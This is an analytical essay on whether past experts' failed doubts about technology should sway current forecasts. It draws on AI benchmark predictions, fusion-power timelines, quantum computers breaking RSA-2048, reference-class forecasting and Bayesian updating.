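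Amodei's forecast may have been about a year early too. He said in March 2025 that it would come true in three to six months. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. His forecast was about code in general, and an AI company is where it would happen first. Still, the delay fits Todd's suggested rule that whatever AI companies' leaders say will happen in six months takes between six and eighteen.

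That rule fails for the boldest claims. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said in 2025 that by 2026 AI would probably do any job on a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, AI does not do this.

A doubter can be right and wrong about AI in the same year. In 2025 Gary Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Taylor marked this correct. That July Marcus also dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI's progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", but Todd counts Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the few people who foresaw what happened.

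### Two people who marked themselves

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money. He then wrote in Vox that worries about AI were distracting them from the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) now calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was mistaken.

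He blames two habits. He assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding, and he took their lack of response as a sign that it wasn't. He also distrusted any argument that required large leaps of imagination. He now gives more credit to the people who made those arguments. He used to dismiss outright their prediction that the economy will grow by 30 per cent a year, and is now extremely sceptical of it.

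His reasoning is better than the usual argument from past doubters, because he is trusting particular people who were right about the same subject. But his evidence has a selection effect, because the people he names from the conference went on to help found companies and research groups, and he doesn't count those who made similar bets on ideas that failed. He does mention the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case in which this kind of speculation went badly. He also works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risks. The enthusiasts have been right that AI would improve quickly and matter a great deal. Their warnings that it could cause a catastrophe are a separate forecast, which these successes do not test.

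In 2018 Rodney Brooks predicted that the next big idea in AI would be generally accepted no earlier than 2023, and that somebody had already published the key paper. Both predictions turned out to be true. ChatGPT became famous at the end of 2022, and Google researchers had described the design behind it in June 2017. In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks answers "No and yes" to whether he saw language models coming. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the big idea would be.

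That verdict is fair, because his forecast would have scored just as well if the next big idea had been a better robot hand. It was a reasonable estimate of how long a new idea takes to spread, but it would have given a listener in 2018 no reason to expect a machine that could write essays.

### Benchmarks and the world outside

The most optimistic group with a good record is the 421 people who forecast 2025 AI progress in a survey for the website AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

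| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
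| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, where they had past scores to extend. They made their largest errors on questions about the wider world, where they underestimated revenue growth and overestimated the rise in public concern. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold, while public concern barely rose.

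Other groups have kept expecting progress to slow down. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on the longest software tasks AI can complete four times out of five, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours.

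Todd was more optimistic than most, but he explains that he also underestimated the pace of progress. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent looks small, but it is a doubling, and if the score keeps doubling at a steady rate, it will next rise from 4 to 8 per cent.

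AI has come to resemble the rest of computing, where Albright thought forecasters did well by extending steady trends. AI had few such trends in Simon's day, but it has them now, and doubters who ignore them have usually been wrong. However, these trends are only a few years old, and a new one can begin without warning, as happened with MATH.

Doubts about how quickly AI will change daily life have been much more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, to explain why he expected robotaxis to spread city by city as each regulator allowed them. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, agrees with most forecasters that it has not yet had a large effect on employment or the size of the economy.

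Even here, the doubters have sometimes been wrong. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters on the standing panel typically expected AI to help with about 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. People have taken up AI faster than the doubters expected, but employers have replaced staff with it much more slowly than the enthusiasts promised.

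## How much weight should past doubters' mistakes carry in a new case?

Doubters' predictions about AI were poor on mathematics and benchmarks but much better on jobs, so it matters what somebody doubted. The table below sorts doubts about flight, atomic energy, computing, fusion, cars and several failed technologies. It includes only doubts that events have settled or very nearly settled, and lists people more than once if they raised different doubts.

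| Kind of doubt | Proved wrong | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | 7: Prevost and Dumas on isolating the blood's colouring matter, Comte on the chemistry of the stars, Kelvin on aeroplanes, Rutherford on atomic power, Leahy on the atomic bomb, Bar-Hillel on automatic translation, David Levy on a computer chess champion | 1: Clarke on perpetual motion |
| Method | 6: Newcomb on known materials and engines, Pickering on fast aircraft, Campbell on Moon rockets, Dreyfus on digital computers at chess and Go, Frank Levy and Murnane on left turns, physicists on Commonwealth's magnets | 4: scientists on making rain with dynamite, Rutherford on protons, Dreyfus on 1960s programs as a route to general intelligence, Bar-Hillel on 1960s translation methods |
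| Timing, up to 15 years ahead | 4: Coulom, Bostrom and Lee Sedol on Go, Brooks on taxis with free choice of destination | 7: ALPAC on translation, David Levy on chess, Tromp on Go, Brooks on the first driverless taxis and on electric cars, Cringely on Tesla, Marcus on AI in 2025 |
| Timing, more than 15 years ahead | 4: the *New York Times* on flight, David Levy on chess titles, Hut on Go, AI researchers on mathematics | 1: Teller on fusion |
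| Value | 2: Newcomb and Melville on commercial flight | 2: US officials on nuclear aircraft, critics of Hyperloop's cost (so far) |
| Whether somebody has already done it | 1: Americans who dismissed reports of the Wrights' flights | 2: physicists on cold fusion, Diamandis on Theranos |

Doubts that something could ever happen were wrong in seven of eight cases. Doubts that something would happen within the next fifteen years were right in seven of eleven cases, and doubts about later dates were right in one of five.

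The figure for claims of impossibility is the least trustworthy, because waiting can't confirm that something will never happen, so correct claims rarely get into a count of settled cases. Most of the people who made these claims are also famous because they were wrong. Doubts about the near term are a fairer sample, since several were bets or published forecasts, but they were easier to get right because a given event doesn't happen in most decades.

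The forty-one doubts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they concern only about twenty technologies and some share a single cause. For example, Coulom, Bostrom and Lee all underestimated AlphaGo, and Newcomb and Pickering both assumed that designers would never change a machine's shape. The value row has two doubts on each side, so we can't conclude anything from it. As a rule of thumb, the table supports discounting "never" and far-off dates more heavily than doubts about the next decade, but we can't derive a percentage from it.

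### Reasons, laws and trends

When a doubter gives a reason, other people can look for a mistake in it. Bell found the mistake in Newcomb's reasoning and Papert found the one in Dreyfus's, both while the doubt was still current. Nobody has found a mistake in the physicists' argument that cold fusion would have released deadly numbers of neutrons. Kelvin and Hut gave outsiders no reasoning to examine. Giving a reason did not make a doubter right, though. Newcomb was wrong despite his detailed argument, and Teller was right with only a guess.

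John Holdren, a plasma physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, gives reasons of this kind in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024). One is a calculation about JET, Europe's large tokamak:

1. In late 2023 JET released 69.3 megajoules of fusion energy in six seconds, an average of 11.6 megawatts.
2. Neutrons carry 80 per cent of that energy, and a plant could turn at most half of their share into electricity. It could convert about 90 per cent of the rest.
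3. The result would be about 7 megawatts of electricity.
4. JET drew about 500 megawatts to run, so it fell short by a factor of about 70.

The neutrons' share will be the same in any reactor that uses this fuel, but the 500 megawatts is specific to JET, whose copper magnets used much of the power. Superconducting magnets need far less, so treating 70 as the distance to a working plant would repeat Newcomb's error. Holdren has stronger reasons for doubt. Neutrons weaken a reactor's structure and make it radioactive, so operators might have to replace parts too often for the plant to be profitable, and the cost of building it would matter far more than the cheap fuel. He would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

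Real limits of current tools can disappear without warning. Evans cites the inventor Hiram Maxim, who by his own account had solved every problem of flight in the late nineteenth century except the engine. Steam engines were too heavy for their power, and then the internal combustion engine arrived. Evans adds that hoping for an unknown invention isn't a plan, so the doubters of Maxim's day had a fair point. He also suspected that self-driving cars were similarly stuck, and that the last 10 per cent of the work might need something new. Waymo's driverless taxis have since got past that point, though only inside mapped areas.

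The clearest warning that a doubt would fail was a measured trend against it, as with chess ratings and the AI benchmarks of 2025. A flat trend was much weaker evidence for a doubt, as Dreyfus found when chess programs began to improve.

### Many routes to one goal

Gwern Branwen, who writes essays on statistics and technology, argues in *Technology Forecasting* that doubters often judge a technology by only one design. He writes that a critic of the Wright brothers would have been right that their methods could never reproduce the flight of birds, but wrong to conclude that people would not fly. Langley's critics in 1903 made a similar mistake when they correctly doubted his machine but also doubted that people would fly.

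The arithmetic depends on whether a project needs every step or only one of several routes:

chance if every step must work = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

chance if any one route will do = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose a doubter gives each of five flying machines a 20 per cent chance of flying. Betting against any one of them is sensible, but if the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one flies is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

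Branwen's example of the opposite mistake is cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. A critic who gives each of four steps a 10 per cent chance and multiplies them gets an overall chance of one in 10,000. Branwen objects that there are ways around each step. For example, the bodies might stay frozen even if the company storing them went bankrupt. He would accept a proof that the information in a brain is lost within hours of death, because no route avoids that problem. He also accepts doubts about a step that every known route requires.

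Fusion companies are trying several routes to a hot plasma, but most of their designs share a materials problem. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports on 56 companies, of which 48 per cent use magnets and 21 per cent squeeze the fuel, usually with lasers. Most designs need walls that survive years of radiation, and in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory names materials as the biggest obstacle. If five routes give a 67 per cent chance of a good plasma and the shared materials problem has a 40 per cent chance of being solved, the chance of a plant is 27 per cent.

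Branwen's examples, such as the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Edison's lamp, are all successes, so they can't show how often people fail to reach a goal that has many routes. Alternative routes can also lead people to abandon a technology, as missiles and in-flight refuelling did with the nuclear-powered bomber.

### A procedure

A listener facing a new dispute can work through five steps.

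1. State the claim with a date and a test that a stranger could apply. "Fusion by 2028" fails this. According to Neuhauser, Helion's contract with Microsoft requires its plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, and it is unclear whether connecting includes supplying electricity. Doubters and enthusiasts could both declare victory.
2. Choose a base rate, or better, two.
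3. Estimate how often experts raise this kind of doubt against technologies that succeed and against those that fail. The argument from past doubters belongs here, and only here.
4. Multiply the odds by the ratio of those two frequencies, as Bayes' rule requires.
5. Check the result against measured trends and other people's forecasts, and adjust for evidence that the base rate leaves out.

### Fusion by 2040

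The "as long again" rule, which uses only the time already spent, gives one base rate for the claim that a fusion plant able to generate 100 megawatts will be in service by the end of 2040. After 75 years of research, with 14 years left, it puts the chance at 14 ÷ (75 + 14), or 16 per cent. Allowing a one-in-three chance that no such plant is ever built lowers this to about 10 per cent.

Holdren's doubt covers the whole period. If, purely as an illustration, experts raise objections like his against 60 per cent of the technologies that arrive by the stated date and 90 per cent of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.67, which lowers the chance of a plant by that date from 10 to 7 per cent. Also assuming that recent progress is three times as likely if a plant is on its way, the chance rises to 18 per cent.

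The other base rate comes from the scored lists, where roughly 40 per cent of technology forecasts for ten or more years ahead came true. Holdren's doubt lowers that to 31 per cent. The factor of three doesn't apply here, because many forecasts on those lists also had progress behind them, and a listener who applied it would count that progress twice.

The answer is therefore between 18 and 31 per cent, depending on the base rate. Ignoring Holdren completely would raise those figures to 25 and 40. In this example, dismissing the doubter adds seven to nine points and switching the base rate adds thirteen to fifteen, so arguments about Lord Kelvin concern the smaller adjustment.

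Other forecasts are more hopeful. On Metaculus' *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility* (2016), the median of 251 forecasters in mid-2025 was November 2041, so they gave the claim nearly an even chance. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) fitted a curve to 45 published statements and concluded that scientists now thought fusion was 17.8 years away, or until about 2040.

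That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. About a dozen of the 45 statements merely repeat the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. The same curve puts fusion 19.3 years away in the early 1990s, which would have meant a plant by about 2012. Fusion companies may also have become less confident. World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* gives the previous year's survey result, when 84 per cent expected fusion electricity on the grid before the end of the 2030s. This year 71 per cent expected commercial electricity by the 2030s, though the two questions may have differed. The other forecasts justify leaning towards 31 per cent, but hardly going far above it.

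### Breaking a code by 2036

RSA-2048 encryption is secure as long as nobody can split a 2,048-bit number into its two prime factors. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this efficiently. The claim to test is that somebody will do this with a quantum computer by the end of 2036.

Researchers keep lowering their estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer. A 2019 design called for about 20 million physical qubits, the error-prone units of a quantum computer. Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) reduced that to under a million, with a run of less than a week. The design in *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) would need fewer than 100,000 for a run of about a month, or a million for eight hours. A doubter who relied on the 20 million figure in 2019 had a good reason, but the estimate has since fallen by a factor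 of about 200.

These calculations are about machines that nobody has built, as *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) states. That paper reduces one version to 51,703 qubits by assuming a different kind of hardware. Falling requirements help only if engineers also learn to build and control that many qubits.

Thirty-two years after Shor's result, the "as long again" rule gives a 24 per cent chance (10 ÷ 42) of a machine arriving in the next ten years, and the same allowance for "never" reduces it to 16. If a panel of physicists doubts that anyone will control enough qubits in time, and such panels doubt 70 per cent of successes and 90 per cent of failures, the chance falls to 13 per cent. If the shrinking estimates are also twice as likely when a machine is on its way as when one isn't, it rises to 23. Starting from 40 per cent and applying only the panel's doubt gives 34. Both ratios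 are again illustrations.

Specialists are somewhat more confident. Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 of them for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* and put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28 to 49 per cent within ten years and 51 to 70 per cent within fifteen, depending on how one interprets the answers. PostQuantum (2026) notes that the ten-year figure is the highest in the survey's seven editions. Mosca runs a quantum security company, so he has an interest in people taking the threat seriously, but the estimates came from the experts he asked.

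### Whose reference class?

One objection is that each side will pick the reference class that suits it. Bob Mumgaard, head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, told a G20 meeting in September that people should "avoid the fallacy that the past is prologue", according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). He pointed to faster computing, AI and better materials. Manheimer, who has said that every fusion start-up will fail, instead emphasizes the past. His *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024) lists only promises that had already failed, such as Helion's promise of breakeven by 2017 and Lockheed's 2014 claim that it would have a prototype within five years.

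*Reference Class Forecasting* (Conversable Economist, 2023) reprints the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about this choice. Some fifty years before telling it, he and his colleagues were writing a school textbook and guessed they would need another one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and he could think of none that had taken less than seven or eight years. His own guess had fallen in the same range as the others' because he had not connected it to what he knew. For harder cases, Kahneman advises looking at several reference classes and thinking again if they disagree.

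For a fusion plant by 2040 they disagree badly:

| Reference class | Starting chance | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' promises of self-driving cars, none of 18 kept | 5% | Doubters |
| Long waits, by the "as long again" rule | 10% | Doubters |
| Technology forecasts for ten or more years ahead | 35–50% | Enthusiasts, mildly |
| Computing forecasts for the year 2000 | 80% | Enthusiasts |

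(The 5 per cent treats the next promise as one more draw after 18 failures, which gives 1 ÷ 20.)

Reporting all four figures is more honest than arguing for one, and a listener can then drop the classes that fit worst. A class is a poor match if the new case differs from its members more than they differ from one another. Carmakers were mostly promising a product within a few years, so their record suits Helion's 2028 date better than a claim about 2040, which is later than many fusion companies' own targets. The computing forecasts did well because equipment was steadily getting cheaper, but fusion plants have no price trend because nobody has sold one. Dropping those two classes leaves figures of 10 per cent and about 40 per cent.

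Mumgaard may be right that the old pace no longer applies, but he would need to say which obstacle the new tools remove. Better computing speeds up the design of magnets and plasmas, but engineers learn whether a reactor wall lasts for years largely by exposing materials to radiation for a long time. Both sides could also name their reference class before they look up its success rate.

### What a small chance can justify

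How much a listener should believe and what the listener should do are separate questions. Preparing is worth its cost when

chance × loss avoided > cost of preparing

If a hospital could spend $1 million on new encryption to prevent a $40 million leak of patient records, a 5 per cent chance of a code-breaking machine would justify the spending, even though the machine probably wouldn't arrive. The expected saving would be $2 million, and the hospital would break even at a 2.5 per cent chance. It might also have to start early. If the records must stay secret for fifteen years and the change takes five, an eavesdropper who stores messages sent before the change is complete could use a machine that arrives within twenty years to read some of them while they are still sensitive.

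Ord uses the argument from past doubters only to justify taking precautions. Aird thinks Ord's historical cases are less clear-cut than they look, but says in *Failures in technology forecasting* that he strongly agrees with Ord's conclusion. Concluding from past doubters' mistakes that the technology is coming is a different and much stronger claim, and the size of the danger does not support it.

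The 5 per cent estimate needs a basis, though. Anybody can attach a catastrophe to an invention that experts reject, and their rejection is no reason to give the invention one chance in twenty. What people do with the estimate also matters. A hospital that updates its encryption loses little if no code-breaking machine is built, but one that had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have lost far more.

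High stakes can also be a reason to act on a doubt. Holdren worries that hopes of early fusion will distract people from existing ways to limit climate change, but he fully supports paying for the research. The estimated chance of 18 to 31 per cent for 2040 is ample reason to fund experiments, but a government planning its electricity supply for that year should assume that no fusion plant will be running.
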